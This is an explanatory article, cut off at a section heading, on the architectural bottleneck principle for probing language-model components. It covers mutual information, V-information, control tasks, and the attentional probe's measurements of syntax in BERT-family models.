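# The Architectural Bottleneck Principle: probing a neural network with copies of its own components

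## What a probe measures, and three answers on how powerful it should be

The architectural bottleneck principle (ABP) is the rule that a probe should have the same architecture as the neural network component it is used to study. Probes are small models that researchers train to predict some property of a text, such as its grammar, from a network's internal activity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed the rule in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* as a way to measure how much information a component could extract from the activity that reaches it. Researchers had already argued for several years about how powerful a probe can be before its success is no longer evidence about the network.

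### Networks, probes and trees

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every word, called the word's representation at that layer. Above the input layer, a word's representation also depends on the surrounding words, so "love" has different representations in "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". Most of the work in this dispute used ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018 that are tiny by current standards. ELMo has an older, recurrent design, while BERT is a transformer, like most language models since.

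In a transformer, words affect one another's vectors only through attention heads. A head scores every pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a "key" matrix and the other's by a "query" matrix, then taking the dot product of the results. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, which set how much each word contributes to another word's new vector.

To probe such a network, researchers freeze its weights, feed it sentences that linguists have annotated, and store the representations from one layer. They then train a second model, the probe, to predict the annotations from those representations, and score it on sentences that were not in its training data. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that researchers train the two models separately, each only on its own task.

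The most important annotation here is the dependency tree, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "greed can blind love", the verb "blind" is the root, and the other three words depend on it. "Greed" is its subject, "can" is its auxiliary and "love" is its object. (Linguists call the word that another word depends on its "head", which is unrelated to attention heads.) A simpler and very common target is the part of speech, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

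How much a representation tells about such a property has a standard measure. An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin carries one bit and a near-certainty almost none. The entropy H(A) of a property A is the average surprise, in other words how uncertain one is about A before seeing anything. The mutual information between a representation R and the property is the part of that uncertainty that R removes:

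I(R;A) = H(A) − H(A|R)

where H(A|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the entropy of an English word's part of speech at 3.61 bits. With BERT's representation of the word in hand, their probe still had 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the representation supplied about 3.4.

### Did the network encode it, or did the probe learn it?

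If a probe labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the network may have worked out parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to do so from its thousands of labelled training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave the standard statement of this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They also gave the limiting case, in which a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the sentence. For example, a full parser applied to a list of words would score very well because of the parser's own analysis.

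Their own figures support this worry. They ran a recurrent network with random weights, which had learned nothing about context, over ELMo's basic word vectors and trained a small neural-network probe on the output. The probe reached 97.1% accuracy on parts of speech. The same probe reached 97.0% on ELMo's trained second layer, so training that layer brought no benefit as measured by accuracy alone.

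### Linear probes

The oldest remedy is to keep the probe so weak that it can learn very little by itself. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave a better reason than weakness for using linear probes. They worked on image classifiers, whose last layer is a linear classifier. Training such a network directly pushes it to arrange its final features so that a linear map can separate the classes. A linear probe at an earlier layer therefore measures how much of that separation the network has achieved by that point. They compared their probes to thermometers that can be placed at many points in the network without disturbing it.

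Alain and Bengio interpret their results using the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. By this theorem, nothing computed from a variable can carry more information about a third variable than the original did, so the layers of a network can only lose information about the image. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the top. They concluded that networks make information more convenient to use, which measuring the amount of information doesn't capture. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of the file. Whether the image shows a lion is at most one bit of information, but a person can get it quickly only from the picture.

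Linear classifiers also have a practical advantage because fitting one is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum and distort the measurement.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of what language models infer about their opponents in repeated games, restates the argument for current models. Normalisation aside, every transformer component receives its input through a linear projection, and the scores for the next word are a linear function of the last representation. As a check, the researchers also tried a probe with two hidden layers, and its performance fell on harder inferences in the same way as the linear probe's. Linear methods also continue to work in settings where they weren't guaranteed to, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory that derives this success from the constraints of the architecture.

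The case for linear probes is weakest in the middle of the network. Alain and Bengio themselves say that linear separability in the intermediate layers is a by-product, since only the last layer is directly pushed towards it. A linear projection is also only the first thing a component does with its input. An attention head then multiplies two projections together, which a plain linear probe cannot do. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict, from ELMo's first layer, which word each word depends on. A bilinear probe (the nearest thing to a linear one for pairs of words) got 89.0% right, and a probe with two hidden layers got 93.9%. Some of that gap may come from the stronger probe learning the task, which is the original puzzle again, but it is hard to rule out that ELMo encodes some syntax in a way the simplest probes can't read. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats this as more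 or less settled and asks which nonlinear families of probe one could justify on principle.

### The most powerful probe available

Pimentel and his co-authors took the opposite view in 2020. They argued that if probing is meant to measure how much information a representation holds about a property, it should estimate the mutual information between the two, and the choice of probe then follows mathematically.

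Nobody knows the true H(A|R), because nobody knows the true probabilities. What a researcher can compute is the probe's average surprise at the correct answers, its cross-entropy, written H_q(A|R) for a probe q. Cross-entropy is never lower than the true conditional entropy, so

I(R;A) ≥ H(A) − H_q(A|R).

The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which measures how badly the probe approximates them. A better probe shrinks the gap and so tightens the lower bound, and a looser bound has no advantage. On this view, Pimentel and colleagues called it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe learned the task. A probe that learns the task from R has shown that the information was in R, because the probe had no other source for it.

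I find no fault in the derivation, and neither did its authors, which is what makes their next step so awkward for them. 

BERT computes the vectors R at a given layer from the sentence S alone, so by the data-processing inequality R cannot contain more information about the sentence's syntax A than S does, that is, I(R;A) ≤ I(S;A). If no two sentences ever get the same vectors, S can in principle be recovered from R. S is then a function of R, and the same inequality gives I(S;A) ≤ I(R;A), so the representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

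In 2020, it seemed safe to assume that different sentences get different vectors. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so a collision would be very unlikely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different inputs get different representations in models that process text from left to right. The theorem holds "almost surely", for the representation at the last position, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the hidden activity. BERT processes text in both directions, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the 2020 argument still rests on its assumption there.

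Because of this equality, estimating mutual information reveals little about a network. We know before the experiment that the answer will be the same for every layer and every model that gives different sentences different representations. Nikolaou and colleagues' result also holds for random initial weights, so an untrained network of that kind would score as high as a trained one. A perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines its own syntax, which is a property of English. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves in 2020, writing that looking for syntax in representations was "nonsensical" under their own definition. They urged the field to work out what it means for information to be easy to extract.

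Their experiments supported the same conclusion. As a baseline they used fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. The estimates of how much information BERT's vectors hold about parts of speech were higher than those for fastText in only five of eleven languages. In several others they were lower, which in theory is impossible, since fixed word vectors can't hold more information than vectors that also reflect the context. The probes had limited data and had failed to find all the information that was there.

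Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same algebra to defend Hewitt and Liang's question. Rearranged, it gives the probe's loss as H(A) − I(R;A) + KL, where KL is the divergence of the probe from the truth. A low loss can therefore come from high mutual information or from a small divergence, which are the two possibilities Hewitt and Liang wanted to tell apart. This seems right. If all layers carry the same information, as the equality implies, then any difference in loss between them must come from the divergence term, which reflects how well this probe, with this much data, fit each layer. Probing experiments had therefore been measuring how easy the information is to extract.

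### Simple probes, or a price on complexity

Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to find out how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. For parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag in every sentence. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", it always counted as an adverb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with such a task, so the probe has to recognise each word and recall its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

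On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe gained only 0.1 points on real parts of speech but 21.6 on the random ones, which it had to memorize, so its extra accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. They concluded that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the representation it is given. They did not insist on linear probes. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real parts of speech by 0.1 points, while dropout, the usual way of restraining probes, had little effect on selectivity.

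Selectivity has drawn two good objections. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues asked why memorising should count against a probe when knowing a language involves a great deal of it. They also noted that a lookup table with no trained parameters solves the control task about as well as anything can. The second objection is that the control score mixes the probe's capacity to memorise with how easily word identity can be read from the layer, because random tags depend on word identity and representations encode it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that extracts parts of speech by prompting the model, and the probe scored 74.48% on random tags. It had the lowest selectivity in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence indicated that it was the most selective. Hewitt and Liang themselves used differences in how easily word identity can be read to explain why probes were more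 selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first.

Pimentel and colleagues had proposed an alternative, the control function, which keeps the labels but degrades the representation, for instance by replacing each vector with a fixed one per word. Zhu and Rudzicz argued that the two controls have nearly the same error. Their experiments support this less convincingly than their algebra does. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English and 0.09 in French. They count this as agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations about as low.

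Control tasks are still used despite the objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the check on a high probe score, and researchers now tailor the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict which will succeed when patched in. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

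Other researchers explicitly weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) showed that minimising complexity alone gives absurd results, because the simplest probes do better on vectors that merely number the words than on BERT. They proposed plotting accuracy against complexity and comparing representations by the whole frontier, the set of probes that no other probe beats on both measures.

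Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined the two into one measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. On ELMo's input layer, their probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was far longer (267 kilobits against 163).

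Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limited the data rather than the probe and asked how much information a learner could extract after seeing a given number of examples. Their measure does not obey the data-processing inequality, so a network's processing can make a sentence more informative to such a learner. A learner with few examples can also do worse with a rich representation than with none.

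*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes the field's distinctions: information can be present, it can be linearly decodable, and between the two it can take more or less effort to extract. That effort, measured in bits or examples, is the effort of an outside learner, and the network may be better or worse equipped than that learner. Only Alain and Bengio tied the probe to a part of the network, and their reasoning covers the final layer. Neither the total information nor the effort of an outside probe measures how much syntax an attention head halfway up a transformer can extract.

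## The case for copying the component

Training sets the weights in an attention head's matrices, but it cannot make the head compute something its architecture cannot express. In 2022, Pimentel and colleagues based the architectural bottleneck principle (ABP) on this limit. They reasoned that a network can use only what its components can extract, so a probe should have the same limit. Researchers freeze the network up to the component, replace the component with a copy that has random weights, and train the copy to predict the property.

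The probe measures how much the component could extract from its input. The amount of information the input contains is the mutual information, which by their 2020 argument is the same at every layer. How much the component actually extracts depends on its trained weights, which the probe discards. A high score therefore doesn't show that the trained component uses the information. A low score is more informative, provided the probe was trained well, because no setting of the component's weights could extract much more.

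Pimentel and colleagues describe the method as a reversed ablation study. In an ordinary ablation, researchers remove a component and measure how much worse the whole network performs, which shows how important the component is but not what it contributes. In this method, they keep everything before the component and measure how well the component can do a task, such as parsing, that they believe helps the network. The comparison is a little loose because an ablation tests the trained component, while the probe is a retrained copy.

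### How the principle relates to the earlier ones

The final layer of a language model is normally a linear map followed by a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. A probe that copies this layer is a linear probe, so the ABP leads to the same probe that Alain and Bengio recommend, but only for the final layer.

A component powerful enough to recover everything in its input would need a probe that estimates the full mutual information. The ABP limits the probe's capacity, as advocates of simple probes wanted, but the copy would still be the right probe even if a simpler one scored almost as well.

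*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also starts from the final layer but arrives at a different set of probes. If two models with linear final layers always produce the same scores, then under standard conditions their last representations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. These differences are arbitrary, so a family of probes should not depend on them. The only finite-dimensional families that meet this condition consist of all polynomials up to some degree, and linear probes are the degree-one case. The theory therefore allows quadratic probes even if no component computes a quadratic, whereas the ABP allows a probe only if it copies a component.

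### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied the measure that the ABP needs. Their motivating case is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an eavesdropper with ordinary means learns almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of permitted predictors, each of which takes a representation and returns a probability for every value of the property. The conditional V-entropy is the average surprise of the best of them:

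H_V(A|R) = inf over q in V of E[−log₂ q(A|R)]

Here E is the average over the true data, and "inf" is the lowest value that members of V reach or come arbitrarily close to. The V-entropy H_V(A) is the same quantity for predictors that get no representation. V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(R→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|R)

The arrow shows direction, which matters because a code can be easy to compute from a message even when computing the message from the code is infeasible. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with errors of a fixed size, V-information equals R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of the target.

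Under the ABP, V is the set of all functions that the component can compute, one for each setting of its weights. Pimentel and colleagues then define the V-coefficient, the share of the available information that the component could reach:

C_V(A|R) = I_V(R→A) / I(R;A)

Neither number depends on the component's actual weights. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems with the same one bit of V-information, one of which classifies every case correctly while the other gets half of them wrong. Restricting V to the single trained system does not solve the problem, because if that system makes all-or-nothing predictions, one mistake produces infinite surprise and the subtraction is undefined.

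### A worked example

Let r1 and r2 be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be whether they are equal. The label's entropy is 1 bit. Knowing both values determines the label, so the mutual information between the pair and the label is also 1 bit.

Suppose first that V contains the predictors of logistic regression, which turn a score w1·r1 + w2·r2 + b into a probability of "equal". Define the margin as the score when the values are equal and minus the score when they differ, so that a large margin means a confident correct answer. In the four equally likely cases the margins are

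w1 + w2 + b, −w1 − w2 + b, −w1 + w2 − b, w1 − w2 − b

and they add up to zero whatever the weights. The surprise in a case with margin m is log₂(1 + e^−m) bits. This function is convex, so its average is never lower than its value at the average margin, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The best linear predictor does no better than a coin toss, and the V-information is 0 bits.

Now let the score be c·r1·r2 + b. With b = 0, the margin is c in all four cases. The surprise is 0.45 bits at c = 1 and 0.01 bits at c = 5, approaching zero as c grows. The V-information is therefore the full 1 bit, and the V-coefficient rises from 0 to 1 with no change in the representation.

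An attention head multiplies two words' vectors in this way. Its score for a pair is (K·r1)ᵀ(Q·r2). If each vector is a single number, K and Q are too, and the score is KQ·r1·r2. If the only competing word has a score of zero, the softmax turns this score into exactly the predictor above.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* includes an experiment of this kind, with the two values hidden in 64-dimensional vectors. A linear probe scored 0.501, where chance is 0.5, and a quadratic probe scored 1.000. Grammar has similar cases, such as an English verb agreeing with its subject when both are singular or both are plural. Whether they agree therefore depends on a product of features of the two words. The researchers used linear probes to read features of each word from three small language models, then combined them. They scored each combination by the chance that it ranks a random agreeing pair above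 a random disagreeing one. A weighted sum scored 0.73 to 0.76, and a combination built on one product of two weighted sums scored 0.90 to 0.96.

### Why ordinary probing estimates V-information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues first noted in *Conditional probing* (2021) that researchers who train a probe in the usual way are already estimating V-information. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower its cross-entropy, which is the search over V in the definition. The probe's cross-entropy on new sentences then estimates H_V(A|R). Since H_V(A) does not depend on the representation, the layer with the lowest cross-entropy also has the most V-information.

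Hewitt and colleagues declined to say which V is correct and treated each choice as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. The ABP instead bases the choice of V on the component's architecture, which one can look up.

V-information can also increase from one layer to the next, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. A predictor in V may be unable to carry out some step of the processing, so it can predict better once the network has done that step. In the example, suppose an earlier layer computes r1·r2 and adds the result to the vector. A linear probe, which could extract nothing before, can now extract the full bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit. V-information can therefore distinguish between layers, and between trained and untrained networks.

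Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, report that usable information rises and falls across the layers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 models. They measured how much a passage of text helped each layer predict the words of a question about it. But they read every layer through the model's own trained final layer instead of searching for the best predictor. Their figures, some of them negative, are therefore closer to what the final layer does extract than to what it could. Below the top of the network, the figures also depend on giving the final layer vectors it never normally receives.

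### What a layer adds to a baseline

The main purpose of *Conditional probing* was to separate what a layer adds from what the input words already reveal. Researchers usually subtract the score of a baseline, such as the fixed word vectors at the input, from the layer's score. This can mislead because a layer that kept only the part-of-speech information that word identity doesn't provide would score below the baseline, even though it holds exactly what the baseline lacks.

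Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline B together with the representation, and another on the baseline together with a vector of zeros. The difference between them estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(R→A|B) = H_V(A|B) − H_V(A|B,R)

In the worked example, r1 is the baseline and r2 is the representation. Each is useless alone, so ordinary subtraction gives 0 bits. Conditional probing gives 1 bit if the predictors can multiply the two.

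They applied the method to ELMo with linear probes. Under ordinary subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 more bits of information about coarse parts of speech than the baseline, and the second had 0.16 more. The conditional figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the layers came from how well each preserved information already available in the input. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, part-of-speech information missing from the input also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had indicated.

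A gain in bits still depends on how much there was to gain. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, then shifted the data so that a hidden quantity became harder to infer. The conditional gain for one target, measured in R², fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest gain that the full input allowed also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the share recovered stayed at 0.95. The drop in gain alone would have suggested that the representation had got worse. The V-coefficient is a similar share, but it uses mutual information as the ceiling and subtracts no baseline. It too will be too high if the ceiling is estimated too low, a weakness Garg points out in his own measure.

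### Predicting without the representation

To compute H_V(A), a probe built to read representations has to predict A without one. Xu and colleagues require V to satisfy a condition they call optional ignorance. For every distribution that a member of V can output, V must also contain a member that outputs that distribution whatever the input. Otherwise a representation might make a predictor's guesses worse than they would be without it, and V-information could be negative. Most probes meet this condition, because they still have an adjustable constant when the weights on the input are set to zero.

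An attention head has no such constant. If K is zero, all scores are zero and the head can only give every word equal weight. Pimentel and colleagues therefore replace the representations with position embeddings, trainable vectors that depend only on a word's position in the sentence. If V includes heads that take these embeddings as input, it meets the requirement at any given sentence length, because copying one sentence's vectors into the position embeddings makes a head produce the same distribution for every sentence of that length. H_V(A) is then the uncertainty of a head given the sentence's length but none of its words.

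Pimentel and colleagues also state that V-information never exceeds mutual information, which would keep the V-coefficient at or below 1, but this is not true for every V. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) state in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* that V-information is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose that the label is a fair coin, that R predicts it correctly 90% of the time, and that members of V can only give probabilities of 90% or 10%. With R, the best member gives the true probabilities, and its average surprise is 0.47 bits. Without R, it has to put 90% on one side, and its average surprise is 1.74 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. The V-information is therefore 1.27 bits and the mutual information only 0.53 bits, even though this V satisfies optional ignorance.

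The bound does hold if H_V(A) equals the true entropy. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) meets this condition by using the true entropy as the first term. A head reading position embeddings may not be able to match the true distribution of syntax trees, so it is safer to treat the V-coefficient as an approximate share.

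### What the probe's loss is made of

A trained probe may also fall short of the best predictor in V. Pimentel and colleagues split its measured loss on test data, L, into four parts:

L = H(A|R) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

- ε₁ = H_V(A|R) − H(A|R) is the expressivity limit, the cost of allowing only predictors in V.
- ε₂ = H_θ(A|R) − H_V(A|R) is the training shortfall, where H_θ is the true cross-entropy of the probe with the weights θ that training found.
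- ε₃ = L − H_θ(A|R) is the measurement error from using a finite test set.

The divergence that Zhu and Rudzicz isolated in 2020 is the sum of ε₁ and ε₂. Applying the ABP requires separating them, because only ε₁ comes from the architecture. In the worked example, the linear predictor's loss of 1 bit is all ε₁. A product predictor whose training stopped at c = 1 would have an ε₁ of zero and an ε₂ of 0.45 bits, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the architecture can extract only 0.55 bits.

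An experiment yields only the total. A large test set makes ε₃ negligible, and Pimentel and colleagues expect ε₂ to be fairly small for a component the size of an attention head. That seems reasonable, but the agreement experiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives reason for caution. A full quadratic combination of the features includes the single product as a special case, so it could do at least as well, but it scored only 0.82 to 0.87 despite fitting its training data almost perfectly. Probes on the models' full vectors, including a bilinear one closer to what a head computes, scored 20 to 32 points below the single product.

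Pimentel and colleagues concede that if V were a very large component, such as the whole BERT architecture, ε₁ would probably be small compared with ε₂, and the measurement would mostly reflect how well the training had gone. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses V-information with large language models as the predictors, has to assume that training found the best predictor, since nothing guarantees it. For such cases, Pimentel and colleagues suggest the data-limited measure of Pimentel and Cotterell. It converges to V-information with unlimited data under certain conditions, but with limited data it describes the learner as much as the component.

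This limits what the upper bound covers. If a head at one layer cannot extract a sentence's syntax, later layers may still transform the vectors until another head can. A bound on everything the network could do from that layer onwards would need a probe that copies all the remaining layers, and the training shortfall is hardest to rule out for a probe that large.

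## The attentional probe and what it found about syntax

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to the attention head because a dependency tree links pairs of words, and heads are the only components of a transformer that take in several words at once. Earlier researchers had also argued, though others disagreed, that transformers rely on syntax when they compute attention weights. A probe with a head's architecture can measure how much of the tree a head could recover while computing its weights, but it can't settle whether transformers rely on syntax to compute them.

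### From attention weights to trees

A head scores each pair of words i and j and turns the scores into weights:

α_ij = (K·r_i)ᵀ(Q·r_j)

w_ij = exp(α_ij) / Σ_j′ exp(α_ij′)

Here r_i is the representation of word i. K and Q each turn a vector of 768 numbers into one of 64, as they do in the models under study. In the attentional probe, K and Q start out random and are trained to predict trees, which means fitting about 98,000 numbers. The probe leaves out a real head's other matrices, which determine what each word passes on once the attention weights are set.

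The equation normalises over the index that goes with Q, whereas a standard head normalises over the keys for a fixed query word. Swapping the names K and Q removes the difference.

To get from weights to trees, we treat w_ij as the weight on word j being the parent of word i (the word that i depends on). The main word of a sentence has no parent among the other words, so treebanks attach it to an artificial root. Pimentel and colleagues give this root a vector that starts as all zeros. While the vector stays at zero, every word's score for the root is also zero, so the probe attaches a word to the root by giving the other words negative scores.

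The probability of a tree a is the product of the weights of its links, divided by the sum of the same product over every tree a′ that the sentence could have:

q(a|r) = ∏_(i,j)∈a w_ij / Σ_a′ ∏_(i,j)∈a′ w_ij

For the sentence "Dogs bark", the head might put a weight of 0.8 on "bark" and 0.2 on the root for "dogs", and 0.7 on the root and 0.3 on "dogs" for "bark". The correct tree attaches "bark" to the root and "dogs" to "bark", so the product of its weights is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The only other tree attaches "dogs" to the root and "bark" to "dogs", which gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The correct tree has probability 0.56/0.62 = 0.90, so the probe's loss is 0.15 bits, compared with 1 bit for a blind guess between the two trees.

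The weights also allow two combinations that the formula leaves out. The two words could depend on each other, which would form a loop instead of a tree, or both could attach to the root. Universal Dependencies, the treebank collection used in the experiment, forbids the second case. Parsers don't always learn this rule without help. *Please Mind the Root* (2020) found that a strong parser broke it in 1.8% of its trees on average over 63 treebanks, and in 24% for Kurmanji, which had only 20 training sentences.

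A real head applies neither rule. Taken separately, the weights above give the two correct links a joint probability of 0.56, a loss of 0.84 bits. The tree formula raises this probability, so the probe is a copy of a head with some knowledge about trees added at the output. The predictor that is given no words uses the same formula, so the subtraction in V-information removes some, but not necessarily all, of this advantage.

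The softmax, however, has no effect on the result. Every word has exactly one parent, so every tree's product contains exactly one weight from each word. The softmax denominators are therefore the same for all trees and cancel. The weight a word puts on itself drops out for the same reason, so the example could ignore it.

### Summing over every tree

Adding up two trees is easy, but the number of possible trees grows very fast with sentence length. *Unbiased and Efficient Sampling of Dependency Trees* (Stanojević, 2022) gives the number of trees with a single link from the root as nⁿ⁻¹ for a sentence of n words. For 15 words, the average length in the English data, that is 15¹⁴, or about 29 million billion.

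The matrix-tree theorem, a nineteenth-century result about graphs, gives a way to compute the sum without listing the trees. *Structured Prediction Models via the Matrix-Tree Theorem* (Koo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) adapts it to trees with a single link from the root. The method starts with a square matrix that has one row and one column per word. In each word's column, the diagonal entry is the total weight on the other words as possible parents, and each remaining entry is the negative of one parent's weight. The method then replaces the first row with each word's weight on the root. The determinant of the resulting matrix is the sum over all the trees.

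For "Dogs bark" the matrix is

[[0.2, 0.7], [−0.8, 0.3]]

and its determinant is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.7 × (−0.8) = 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62, the total from before. Each term corresponds to one choice of the word attached to the root. In a longer sentence a term covers all the trees that share that choice. The obvious way to use the older theorem needs a separate determinant for each choice, while the version by Koo and colleagues needs one for the whole sentence. The time it takes grows with the cube of the sentence's length.

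The same determinant is enough to train the probe. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), whose code Pimentel and colleagues used, show in *Efficient Computation of Expectations under Spanning Tree Distributions* that the determinant's derivatives give the probability of every possible link. Training raises the score of a correct link in proportion to one minus its current probability. The link from "dogs" to "bark" already has a probability of 0.90, so its score rises in proportion to 0.10.

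Since 2025, researchers have also used the name "attention probe" for a tool that monitors language models. As EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes it, the probe scores each token once against a learned query instead of scoring pairs of tokens, then pools the whole text into a single prediction. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether such probes could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes are meant to detect a property and do not measure what one of the model's own heads could extract.

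### The models and the two comparisons

Pimentel and colleagues used treebanks in English, Basque, Turkish and Tamil, and ignored the grammatical labels on the links. They probed multilingual BERT in all four languages, and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, in English only. They also probed an untrained network with BERT's architecture. They set the probe's keys and queries to size 64, as in all three models. A larger probe might have scored better, but it would not have measured what one of these models' heads could do.

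They compared the attentional probe with a weaker probe and a stronger one. The weaker one sets K equal to Q. It descends from the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced to test whether the layout of a network's vectors mirrors the tree. A structural probe is a single matrix B, trained so that the squared distance between two words' transformed vectors,

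‖B(r_i − r_j)‖²,

matches the number of links between them in the tree. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away although it stands right beside it. Joining up the words by the shortest distances then gives a tree. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for simple baselines. The method is still in use on current language models, for instance in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026).

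The distance between two words is the same in both directions, so it can show that they are linked but not which depends on the other. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the method, a second probe gives the direction by predicting each word's depth in the tree. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes the same limitation, and its "polar probe" extends the method to the direction and type of each link.

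The K = Q baseline is a relative of this probe rather than a replica. It scores a pair by the dot product (B·r_i)ᵀ(B·r_j), not by a distance, and the two are not interchangeable:

−‖B(r_i − r_j)‖² = 2(B·r_i)ᵀ(B·r_j) − ‖B·r_i‖² − ‖B·r_j‖²

When the probe compares possible parents j for a word i, the term for i is the same for every candidate and has no effect, but the term for j can still affect the comparison. The baseline also passes its scores through a softmax, which makes it similar to *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021), and trains on whole trees, like the structural parser in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020).

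The stronger probe is a neural parser, which Pimentel and colleagues used to estimate the mutual information. It passes each word's vector through two networks, one for the word as a child and one for the word as a parent, each with up to two hidden layers. It then scores each pair of words as r′_iᵀ W r′_j. With no hidden layers, W could equal KᵀQ, so the parser can represent anything the attentional probe can. They trained 50 versions with random settings and took the best estimate in each language. They used that estimate for every layer and model because they had argued in 2020 that the true value is the same for all of them.

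### How much a head could extract

In English, the estimate of the mutual information was 31.2 bits per sentence. The best layer of each trained model made most of that available to a head:

| Model | Best layer | V-information | V-coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (multilingual) | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

For BERT the shortfall is 3.2 bits per sentence, or about 0.2 bits per word. One head with the right K and Q could therefore recover nearly as much about the tree as a much more flexible parser could. The information was easiest to extract from the middle layers, where earlier probing work had also found syntax.

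The K = Q baseline reached only about 23 bits at its best. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that earlier work, by restricting its probes too much, had underestimated what attention heads have access to. That is true of probes with a single matrix, but the gap may have a fairly narrow cause. When K equals Q, the score for "dogs" depending on "bark" equals the score for "bark" depending on "dogs". If the root's vector also stays at zero, the two trees for "Dogs bark" always get the same score. In a longer sentence, the probe would give a tree the same probability whichever word was attached to the root. It therefore couldn't learn which word that is, which could lose it up to log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits in a 15-word sentence. Most of the five-bit gap could therefore come from missing the direction of dependencies, which Hewitt and Manning had left to a separate probe.

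If training moves the root's vector away from zero, the tie disappears and this explanation fails. The paper specifies only that the vector starts at zero. The code might show whether training moves it, but the repository linked in the paper, rycolab's *attentional-probe*, lists the code as "coming up soon".

### Trained and untrained networks

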